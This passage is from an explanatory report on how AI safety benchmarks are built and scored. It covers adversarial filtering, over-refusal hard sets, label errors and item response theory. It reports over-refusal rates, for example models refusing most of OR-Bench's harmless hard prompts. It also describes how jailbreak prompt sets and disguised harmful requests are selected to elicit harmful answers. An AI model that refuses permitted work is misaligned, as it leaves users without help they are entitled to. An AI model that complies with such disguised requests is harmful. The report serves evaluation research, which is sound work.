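Scores on an easy and a hard tier can be compared fairly only if the tiers cover the same topics in the same proportions, as the illegal-substances prompts show. The languages must also match, because a model's refusal rate varies with language. On the standard set, Opus 4.6 refused 0.35% of harmless requests in Russian and 1.09% in Arabic, and a difference of that size can easily outweigh the effect of rewriting the prompts.

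The same judge also needs to score every tier by the same standard. Sonnet 4.6 did not change between Anthropic's April and June 2026 cards, but its score on harmful requests did. It fell from 98.53% in April to 98.18% in May, after the company introduced the stricter judge and made routine changes to the tests, and then to 97.71% in June, with the new violence prompts. The first drop alone was more than three times the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that Anthropic found statistically significant. Anthropic retests older models for each card, so comparisons within one card are much more reliable than comparisons between cards.

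In longer conversations, difficulty also depends on the simulated user. In April, Mythos Preview behaved appropriately throughout 94% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 76%. In May, Mythos Preview fell to 54% and Sonnet 4.6 to 70%, which reversed their order. Anthropic had switched to a newer model to play the user, which made the simulated users more sophisticated and persuasive. It had also changed the judge and adjusted a small number of the scoring rules. The margins of error are as high as 14 points, but Mythos Preview's 40-point drop is far too large to be chance. The new conversations may have been much harder, or the new judge may have been much stricter, but nobody can tell which from the published scores because Anthropic changed both at once.

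Ideally, the two tiers differ only in the feature the author meant to change. When a request is rewritten, the right answer should therefore stay the same. If a harmful request loses its explicit wording, an honest user might send the same text, and helping may be reasonable. If the benchmark still requires a refusal, the hard tier penalises good judgement. People who haven't seen the original should read the rewritten request and decide how a model ought to respond.

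The best design uses matched pairs, with every request appearing once in each tier. Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 plain requests and 52 of 1,000 disguised ones. If the two sets are unrelated, chance could easily produce that difference. But if the requests are paired, the builder can count those where the model failed only one version. The model might fail 38 requests in both versions, 2 only when plain and 14 only when disguised. If the disguise had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur less than once in 200 tries. The builder also knows exactly which 14 requests the disguise worked on, and a person can read them and judge how much harm the answers would do.

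## Test items chosen because particular models fail them

Adversarial filtering selects test items that models have already failed, whereas rewriting relies on an author's prediction of what will be hard. A filtered set is therefore hard for at least some models, but its difficulty depends on which models the builders used for screening and sometimes on luck. A model used in the screening can look much worse than an equally safe model that was not.

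### How filtering works and where it came from

The procedure usually has five steps.

1. The builders write or collect a large pool of candidate items and label each with the right response.
2. They run one or more *screening models* on every candidate.
3. They keep the items that the screening models fail, according to a rule such as "at least three of six models".
4. People or other models check the labels, either at this point or before the screening.
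5. The builders publish the surviving items as a benchmark or as its hard tier.

The method comes from tests of language understanding, where models had begun to match human scores. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trace its early history in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, used models to write wrong options and to filter out easy questions. HellaSwag repeated this in 2019 with stronger models. AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats until there are few left to remove. Dynabench, a platform from 2021, has people write items while a model answers, so they can keep trying until it fails.

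OpenAI's main set of challenging prompts, called Production Benchmarks, is a close relative, since it also grew out of models' failures.

### Three safety benchmarks and their screening models

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues each one, and a program rates the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers sampled 25 continuations per prompt from each of five standard models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL. They flagged 1,225 prompts as challenging because each of the five models produced at least one continuation rated 0.9, so by that standard all five necessarily fail every prompt in the subset. For comparison, at a lower threshold of 0.5, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts in the full dataset and 48% of the rest.

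Requiring all five models to fail excludes prompts that only one of them fails on. But the definition of failure is broad, since one bad continuation in 25 is enough. If each model had a 5% chance of writing a continuation that toxic on any one try, a prompt would still have about a 20% chance of being included.

Researchers still use these prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), a paper on making models less toxic, tests on roughly 1,199 "challenging" prompts from the dataset, presumably most of the same subset. The prompts are ordinary web text, and they count as challenging because GPT-3 and its contemporaries failed them, but the paper describes them as specifically designed to test whether models produce toxic text.

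For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They screened these questions with the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using a standard question-answering prompt. They sampled several answers to each question and dropped the questions that the model consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on the model. The benchmark includes both sets.

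The paper gives average truth scores, from 0 to 1, for the whole benchmark and for the unfiltered questions. The averages for the filtered questions can be calculated from these.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt used in screening | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
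| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The filter selected for the weaknesses of the screening model with one prompt. The filtered questions are much harder for that model, somewhat harder for its closest relatives, and no harder for UnifiedQA, which has a different design and training. With a different prompt, they are barely harder even for the screening model, though that prompt also made it more likely to give a non-committal answer, which counts as truthful.

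The paper's best-known finding is that the largest models were generally the least truthful. On the whole benchmark, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.21 and the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.24. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the larger model scored slightly higher, though a gap that small could be chance. The filter therefore seems to explain why the largest GPT-3 came last in its family.

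The screening does not explain why larger models were less truthful. On the unfiltered questions, the smallest GPT-3 still scored best in its family, with 0.38. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in the screening, also became less truthful with size, falling from 0.38 to 0.29 on the same questions. Lin and colleagues then turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better on those versions, so odd phrasing probably did not cause the trend.

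*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to over-refusal. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. Most recent models refused few of them, so the researchers also built a hard set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, from prompts that at least three large, recent models refused. The six such models the paper names as examples are Gemini 1.5 Pro and the five marked "yes" below.

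| Model | Named as a screening model | Refused, all 80,000 prompts | Refused, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | Yes | 0.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, early 2023 version | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |

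The early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly four times as many of the 80,000 harmless prompts as Claude 3 Opus did, but on the hard set Opus looks much more prone to refusing. The order within the Llama 2 family also reversed. Of its three models, the 70-billion-parameter one refused the fewest prompts on the full set and the most on the hard set. Cui and colleagues think this reversal may be due to how they built the hard set.

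If the six named models did all the screening, their refusal rates on the hard set had to average at least 50%, because a prompt was included only if at least three of the six refused it. The actual average is 62%. Cui and colleagues warn that the hard set raises refusal rates and that the full set is closer to ordinary use. Even the full set consists of prompts written to provoke refusals, so Opus's 9% refusal rate on it is probably well above the share of harmless requests it refused in ordinary use.

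### How luck gets into a hard set

A language model's answers are usually somewhat random, so it can fail a prompt it would normally pass. A filter based on a single run keeps these chance failures along with the real weaknesses.

Suppose model A has a real weakness on 50 of 1,000 prompts and fails each of them with probability 0.8. It fails each of the other 950 with probability 0.05. On average, one run will produce 40 failures from the first group and 47.5 from the second. If these failures become the hard set, more than half of it will be prompts that A passes 95% of the time.

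A scores 0% on the hard set because the builders kept only the prompts it failed. If they run A again, it will fail about 32 of the 40 weak prompts but only two or three of the others, so its score will rise to about 61% even though the model has not changed. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases selected for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again.

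Suppose model B also fails 8.75% of the 1,000 prompts, but its failures are unrelated to A's. The hard set is then an ordinary sample for B.

| | All 1,000 prompts | Hard set, screening run | Hard set, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91% | 0% | 61% |
| Model B | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The two models are equally safe on the full pool, but B looks far safer on the hard set. A developer could report A's 0%, test an identical model under a new name, and announce a 61-point improvement.

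A's low score has two causes. The gap between 0% and 61% is due to luck and disappears in a new run. The gap between 61% and 91% remains in a new run because it reflects real weaknesses, and the items that expose them make up about 46% of the hard set but 5% of the pool.

Screening each prompt several times mostly solves the first problem. If the builders run A five times and keep only the prompts it fails at least four times, they will keep about 37, nearly all of them real weaknesses. A will score about 11% in the screening runs and 20% in a new one, so luck now accounts for only nine points. B still scores 91%. The repeated runs identify A's weaknesses more accurately but make the comparison between A and B less fair.

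The fewer weaknesses the models share, the more unfair the comparison is. If B had the same weak prompts as A, it would also score about 61% on the single-run set, and comparing the two on a new run would be fair. Real models share some weaknesses but not all.

Chance probably had little effect on the OR-Bench-Hard results. Cui and colleagues tested models at a temperature of zero, which makes answers nearly repeatable. When they raised the temperature in steps to 1.0, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on the hard set stayed between 95.5% and 96.7%. The jump in Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate from 9% to 91% therefore comes mostly from selecting prompts that it reliably refuses.

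### Whether filtered sets treat models fairly

Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this question. They took four datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and two about common sense, and filtered each dataset with AFLite once for each of 18 screening models. They scored all 18 models on every filtered version. They trained separate copies of each model for filtering and scoring, so a chance error during filtering could not directly lower a model's score.

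The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

But filtering hurt the screening model's results most. When the researchers filtered with a given model and then ranked all 18, that model usually fell several places from its rank on the unfiltered data. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Since separate training runs rule out most of the luck, this looks like the second effect in the example above, in which the filter over-represents weaknesses particular to the screening model.

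The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of screening model, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness because much of the change may be noise. Once filtering has pushed every score into the range from 35% to 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. On the two common-sense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

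Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to try to fool a model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about at chance on those rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. If the questions were only too hard for RoBERTa-Large, it would have scored at chance, so its lower score suggests that the writers had collected questions on which it was confidently wrong.

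These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the tasks measured safety. But the safety results from OR-Bench and AutoBencher support the same conclusion.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Filtering can also fill a hard set with mislabeled items. When an item's label is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, so the filter keeps the item.

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 prompts labelled harmless, and 1% of the labels are wrong, so 100 prompts are actually harmful. A screening model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. A filter that keeps only the refused prompts then keeps 90 mislabelled prompts and 495 correctly labelled ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 15%. If a better screening model refuses only 1% of the harmless prompts, the filter keeps 90 mislabelled prompts and 99 others, so nearly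 half the hard set is mislabelled. Label errors that hardly matter in the full pool can therefore make up a large share of the hard set, and that share grows as screening models improve.

Five people had labelled each item in the two sentence datasets. Consistent with this reasoning, Phang and colleagues found that the labellers agreed less on the items that survived filtering, and that agreement fell further as the screening models became stronger. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round. The researchers could not tell how many of the surviving items were mislabelled and how many were ambiguous or so difficult that careless people got them wrong.

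Items with low agreement between human raters can still be useful. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human judgements and testing whether a model can predict how they divide. Most benchmarks score against a single majority answer, which makes comparisons between models depend on the items where that answer is least certain. In safety tests, the hard tier could therefore largely measure agreement with one side of a dispute, like the one between the psychiatrists who rated mental health responses.

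A careful label check can keep the share of mislabelled items small. Two experts read the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench's hard set and between them flagged 38 (2.9%) as possibly unsafe. On review, the researchers considered about nine (0.7%) debatable. One asked for legal ways to bypass customs procedures, which some models took to mean trusted-traveller programmes. These figures are far below the 15% in the example, probably because the three-model vote had already removed most of the harmful prompts before screening. However, the vote introduced its own bias. Two of the three voting models, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also among the six named screening models, and the researchers rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because it called so many prompts unsafe. Opus then failed 91% of the resulting hard set, a score that partly measures its disagreement with the voters about what counts as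 harmless.

An outside reader disagreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on 7 of 100 randomly chosen questions, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the reader's mistakes. The sample mixed filtered and unfiltered questions. Checking the two kinds separately would be an easy way to find out whether errors are more common among the filtered questions.

### A three-part filter for misuse questions

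Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, combined three screening rules to address several of these problems. They wanted to measure how much a strong but guarded model adds to what a misuser could already get from a weak, unguarded one. Questions that a weak model can answer, or that guarded models answer freely, are useless for this purpose.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset on hazardous knowledge, which gave them 4,800 candidates. They then applied the filters in order.

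| Filter | Models | Purpose | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the capable models choose the same answer | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 | The question has an answer that a capable model can find | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained models refuse | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The question is one that developers intend to block | 1,227 |
| Weak models are wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs | Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x22B | A misuser could not get the answer from a weak model | 50 in biology |

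The pipeline also produced some cybersecurity questions. About 1% of the candidates survived all three filters.

The rule of four wrong answers in five works well against luck. If a weak model knows an answer and gives it 90% of the time, a single run will still put that question in the hard set one time in ten. Under the stricter rule, this happens less than once in 2,000 times. But the rule also discards good questions. A model guessing among four options will get two or more right out of five about 37% of the time, so the filter loses that share of the questions on which the model has no idea. This loss is acceptable if the pool of candidates is large enough.

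Requiring the capable models to agree helps with the label problem, since they will tend to split on a question with no clear answer, but the models may share a mistake. If all three capable models choose the same wrong option and the weak models choose the right one, the filter will keep the question with the wrong answer marked as correct. An expert could check the final 50 questions for such cases in a reasonable amount of time.

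Brown and colleagues also checked whether the questions measured what they were meant to measure. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on the new, filtered biology questions had a correlation of 0.94 with a general measure of biological ability drawn from other benchmarks, compared with 0.11 for the biology questions in the original dataset. The filtered questions therefore seem to be hard because they require more biological ability, not merely because of quirks in the two weak models.

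The refusal rule generalized less evenly across models. When the researchers asked models the biology questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the screening models, answered only 3% correctly. GPT-5, which took no part in the screening, answered about 1% correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% right and o3-mini 78%. These differences are probably good evidence of which models refuse such questions, but Claude's low score comes partly from the filter and shouldn't count as independent evidence of its caution.

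### Difficulty that carries over to other models

The case for filtering depends on whether items that are hard for the screening models are also hard for other models, and there is good evidence that they can be. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the better of two possible responses to a step in a task. The tasks include web browsing and household robotics, and some concern safety. To sort the pairs into easy, medium and hard, the researchers had three small models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, judge each pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time. Other models were also most accurate on the easy pairs and least accurate on the hard ones. The researchers built the benchmark mainly from medium pairs because models differ little on pairs that are far too easy or too hard.

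Choosing items that the screening models failed still seems to have lowered those models' scores. On the planning tasks, they had the three lowest scores of the 12 models tested, between 32% and 46%, where guessing gives 50%. They are small models and might have scored near the bottom anyway, but other small models scored between 48% and 52%. A hard tier can therefore be hard for models in general and still put the models used to select its items at an unfair disadvantage.

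Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, propose rebuilding safety benchmarks regularly by rerunning the whole selection process. They generated a large pool of adversarial prompts from 200 harmful aims, tried them on four small open models, and selected 500. They judged the result by several criteria, using models that had played no part in the selection:

- *effectiveness*, the average rate at which the prompts produce harmful answers;
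- *separability*, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap;
- *coverage*, the share of the original harmful aims that the selected prompts include;
- *versatility*, the share of those aims for which at least one prompt works on a given model, averaged over models.

The criteria can conflict. The table compares three ways of choosing 500 prompts from the same pool.

| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage |
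|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that beat the most screening models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each harmful aim in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Choosing the hardest prompts made the benchmark worse at telling models apart than choosing prompts at random. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and the hardest set separated 32 of them, compared with 39 for the random set. When most models fail most prompts, scores bunch together near the bottom, as they do near the top on an easy set. A benchmark builder who wants to compare models should therefore not simply maximise the failure rate.

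Zhang and colleagues found little sign of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues reported. When they removed the Llama models from the screening group and rebuilt the benchmark, the attack success rate for a larger Llama model fell from 93.8% to 93.6%, and its rank did not change. Removing the Gemma model lowered a larger Gemma model's rate from 90.2% to 88.6% and changed its rank by one place. When they rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original 500 prompts, only about four of the 45 pairs of models changed order.

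The selection rules probably explain the difference between the two results. Phang and colleagues filtered with one model at a time, which favours items that exploit that model's particular weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that worked on as many of four models as possible, which favours shared weaknesses. Their test was also easier to pass because it used larger or newer relatives of the screening models instead of the screening models themselves. A success rate above 90% also leaves little room for bias to raise it further.

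### Making a filtered set fairer

The results support using several screening models from different developers and keeping items that most of them fail. Builders can also check how many failures the models share. If two models each fail 8.75% of 1,000 prompts and their failures are unrelated, they will have only about eight failures in common. If they have 50 in common, the models share real weaknesses or the labels are wrong, and builders should be able to tell which by reading the prompts.

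Keeping items that *any* of the screening models fails is less useful. Suppose the builders in the earlier example kept every prompt that either A or B failed in one run, and that B has its own 50 weak prompts. On a new run, A and B would both score about 77%, so neither would have an advantage over the other. But a third model, C, with the same overall failure rate and unrelated weaknesses, would still score 91%. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several screening models for similar reasons, but note that the filter would still favour items on which people disagree. Builders need to check labels again after filtering, when the set is small enough for experts to read in full.

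Running the screening models again corrects for items they failed by chance. The builders should publish scores from the new runs and discard the screening answers, which are bound to make those models look worse than they are.

Screening models' results also need separate treatment. Phang and colleagues advise against using the models that shaped a dataset to measure its difficulty. At a minimum, a leaderboard should mark those models and leave them out of the ranking. If there are enough screening models, a better option is to score each one only on the items that would have qualified without its vote. In OR-Bench-Hard, Claude 3 Opus's score would then count only the prompts that at least three other screening models refused. Models from unrelated families would still have an advantage, but a model's score would no longer suffer because its own refusals helped select the prompts.

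Finally, builders can publish scores on a random sample of the unfiltered pool next to the hard-set scores. Lin and colleagues did this in part by reporting their unfiltered questions separately. A reader who sees only that Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard prompts will get a very different impression from one who also sees that it refused 9% of the full pool.

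## Difficulty estimated from many models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) uses every model's passes and failures to estimate how hard each item is and how able each model is, whereas adversarial filtering uses a model's answers only to decide whether to keep an item. The designers of the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, rely on IRT. In 2026 several groups applied it to safety benchmarks. Their results make it easier to choose good items but also cast doubt on whether safety items form a single scale from easy to hard.

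### The two-parameter model

Most of this work gives each item two numbers, or parameters. The probability that a model passes the item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

- *θ* (theta) is the model's latent ability. In a behaviour test it stands for a tendency to respond as the benchmark rewards, so on a refusal benchmark a high θ means a strong tendency to refuse.
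- *b* is the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance of passing.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If a is 3, moving from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises the chance from 18% to 82%. If a is 0.5, the same move raises it only from 44% to 56%.

Only very strict models refuse a refusal item with a high *b*. An item with a low *a* measures strictness poorly, because whether a model passes depends mostly on something else. For HarmBench's copyright items, that may be memorisation.

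### Fitting abilities and items together

Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance, so fitting software searches for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The estimates depend on each other, since an item counts as hard if even able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it passes items that others fail. To handle this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first find the item values that best explain all the answers, averaging over the abilities that models might have. They then hold those values fixed and estimate each model's ability from its own answers.

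Suppose items X and Y each have a 50% failure rate. The models that fail X also do badly on the rest of the benchmark, while those that fail Y are a random mix of strong and weak models. The failure rate doesn't distinguish the two items, but the fit gives X a high discrimination and Y a low one.

The answers determine abilities and difficulties only relative to each other. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts need a convention for the zero and the unit. They usually set these with a *prior*, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing any data. A common prior is that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prior also keeps the estimates finite. Without it, the estimated θ of a model that passes every item would rise without limit, because a higher θ always makes that record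 more probable.

When every model answers the same items, this method gives no extra credit for passing hard ones. In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate then depends on a count of passes weighted by each item's discrimination, so passing a hard item adds no more than passing an easy item with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, because the estimate then has to be adjusted for one model having had a harder set.

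### Why easy items stop being informative

An answer that everyone could have predicted adds almost nothing to what evaluators know about a model. The *information* that an item gives about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes certain.

For example, two items might both have a discrimination of 1.5, with the hard one at difficulty 2 and the easy one at difficulty −2. A model at θ = 1 passes the hard item with probability 0.18 and the easy one with probability 0.99. The formula gives an information value of 0.336 for the hard item and 0.024 for the easy one, so the hard item is about 14 times as informative. The next table adds a weaker and a stronger model.

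| Model's ability | Chance of passing easy item | Information from easy item | Chance of passing hard item | Information from hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −2 | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| θ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.18 | 0.336 |
| θ = 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.336 |

For the weak model, the easy item is about 100 times as informative as the hard one. An item is therefore informative only for models whose ability is close to its difficulty, and a hard tier can be as useless for weak models as an easy tier is for strong ones.

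The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3 for the model at θ = 1, a tester needs about 20 items of difficulty 1, 33 of difficulty 2 or 450 of difficulty −2. For the model at θ = 3, the tester would need about 9,000 of the items of difficulty −2, so adding prompts to an easy tier is a very inefficient way to compare strong models.

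The fit also predicts which items a model should pass. Evaluators can therefore spot runs they shouldn't trust by looking for answers that contradict the difficulty order, such as failures on easy items alongside passes on hard ones.

### Choosing each item from the answers so far

*Adaptive testing* gives each model the items that are most informative for it. The program starts by guessing that the model's ability, θ, is 0 and picks the item that is most informative at that level. It records the answer, updates the estimate and picks the next item the same way.

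With a supply of items of every difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5, and the usual bell-curve prior, the test might begin like this:

1. The model passes an item of difficulty 0, and its estimate rises to 0.49.
2. It passes an item of difficulty 0.49, and the estimate rises to 0.87.
3. It fails an item of difficulty 0.87, and the estimate falls back to 0.57.

The standard error is still about 0.62, so the test has to continue. When all items have the same discrimination, the best next item is the unused one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) explains this rule for tests of coding agents. When discriminations differ, a highly discriminating item whose difficulty is slightly off the estimate can be more informative than a weakly discriminating one that matches it exactly.

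An adaptive test aims for items that the model passes about half the time, so two models may answer entirely different items, and a very safe model could fail nearly as many as an unsafe one. Pass rates are therefore a poor basis for comparison, and evaluators have to compare ability estimates instead. That comparison is reliable only if the fitted difficulties are accurate.

An adaptive test also rarely gives a strong model the blunt requests that nearly every model refuses, so a company still needs to test those separately before release.

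### Savings on six benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, each answered by between 29 and 82 models. The benchmarks range from SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, to SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions. On every benchmark, ranking the models by θ gave nearly the same order as ranking them by raw score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Since θ is close to a weighted count of the same passes, this agreement confirms that the fit worked but is not evidence that θ measures safety better than the raw score does.

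The harder test was whether a few items could reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models. The researchers repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the item parameters on the others and then tested the ten adaptively. The table shows how many items adaptive testing needed to first reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random items did. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row shows the number of items at which the researchers stopped.

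| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items given | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | About 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

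Adaptive testing reduces the number of items needed by 99.9% on AIR-Bench, a collection of adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories, but random selection matched it after roughly 50 items. A few items separate models very sharply. Adaptive testing soon uses them up, while larger random samples begin to include them by chance.

On HarmBench, 17 random items did as well as 17 carefully selected ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models there differ too little for careful selection to matter. On SafetyBench, adaptive testing did better than random selection in very short tests, with a correlation of about 0.71 after 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random selection. Random selection then overtook it and passed 0.90 after about 556 items.

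The SafetyBench result may come from fitting too many questions to too few models. With ten of the 29 models set aside, only 19 were left to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of thousands of questions. Some questions will appear to separate 19 models sharply by chance, and the selection rule tends to pick those questions. Similarly, a hard set made by keeping the questions a screening model got wrong will include many it missed by chance. However, WMDP also had only 19 models for fitting, and adaptive testing kept a small lead there.

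Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect. They split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A prior that discourages extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. With that prior, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of their eight benchmarks.

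A rank correlation of 0.90 also allows many small errors in the ranking. If ten models are ranked and each swaps places with a neighbour (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), the correlation is still 0.94. These short tests are good enough to follow a model during training or to spot a large change, but they are much less suitable for deciding which of two similar models is safer.

### What five units of ability mean

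On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ in fitted ability by nearly five units. They take this spread as evidence that IRT still separates models when their raw scores are close together.

On 1,000 items, those scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and someone who reads only that both models scored above 95% will miss it. But the failure counts already show the difference, and most of the five units comes from the shape of the logistic scale. If all 1,000 items were identical, with a discrimination of 1, the gap between two models' abilities would equal the gap between their log-odds of passing. Those are ln(957/43) = 3.1 and ln(999/1) = 6.9,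 so the counts alone would put the models 3.8 units apart.

The same scale exaggerates the effect of chance among the best models. Three extra failures would lower the better model's log odds from 6.9 to 5.5, but the worse model's only from 3.10 to 3.03. A model that fails one prompt in 1,000 on average will quite often fail none, two or three in a given run. A one-unit gap between the best models may therefore be noise, while the same gap between weaker models reflects a difference of dozens of failures.

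A unit here is also not a standard deviation of the tested models, though the usual prior might suggest it is. A bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would put about 12% of models above 1.19, but at least 87% of these models were at or above that level. For judging risk, "43 failures in 1,000 against 1" is more useful than "five units", because a reader can ask what the 43 failures were.

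WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and a model passes a question by *not* giving the right answer. A high b therefore marks a question that most models answer correctly, so the "hardest" items in the safety fit are the easiest biology questions.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The formula has a single θ, so it assumes that one trait explains a model's answers to all the items. If that holds, the items have one order of difficulty, and a model that answers a hard item correctly can usually answer the easier ones too. A benchmark with an easy tier and a hard tier relies on the same assumption.

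Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked it across their eight benchmarks. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few traits that could explain the correlations among many measurements. This part of the study used the 134 models with a complete set of scored answers.

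One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors and named each after the benchmarks in its group.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
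| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Programs that match strings of text |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether changing the literary style of a harmful request gets a model to comply with it. Health-ORSC covers health questions where the right response depends on context.

Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) but was correlated with contextual harm (0.65). Some statistical criteria support three factors and others two, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion. This rules out a single difficulty scale for the whole suite.

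The factors' names are much less well supported. The paper lists both Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench as tests of refusing harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal factor. The groups of benchmarks also match the types of judge exactly, so AdvBench and Health-ORSC may go together because their judges make the same kinds of mistake rather than because both measure a response to context. The researchers say the names summarise a statistical pattern and nobody has validated them as real traits. Scoring the same answers with different judges would show how much of the pattern depends on the judge.

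### A hard tier that mixes opposed traits

OR-Bench-Hard, the set of harmless prompts, counts in reverse because its scores correlate at about −0.7 with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Judges alone are unlikely to explain this, since a strict model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike. A request that is hard for a strict model can therefore be easy for a permissive one, and vice versa.

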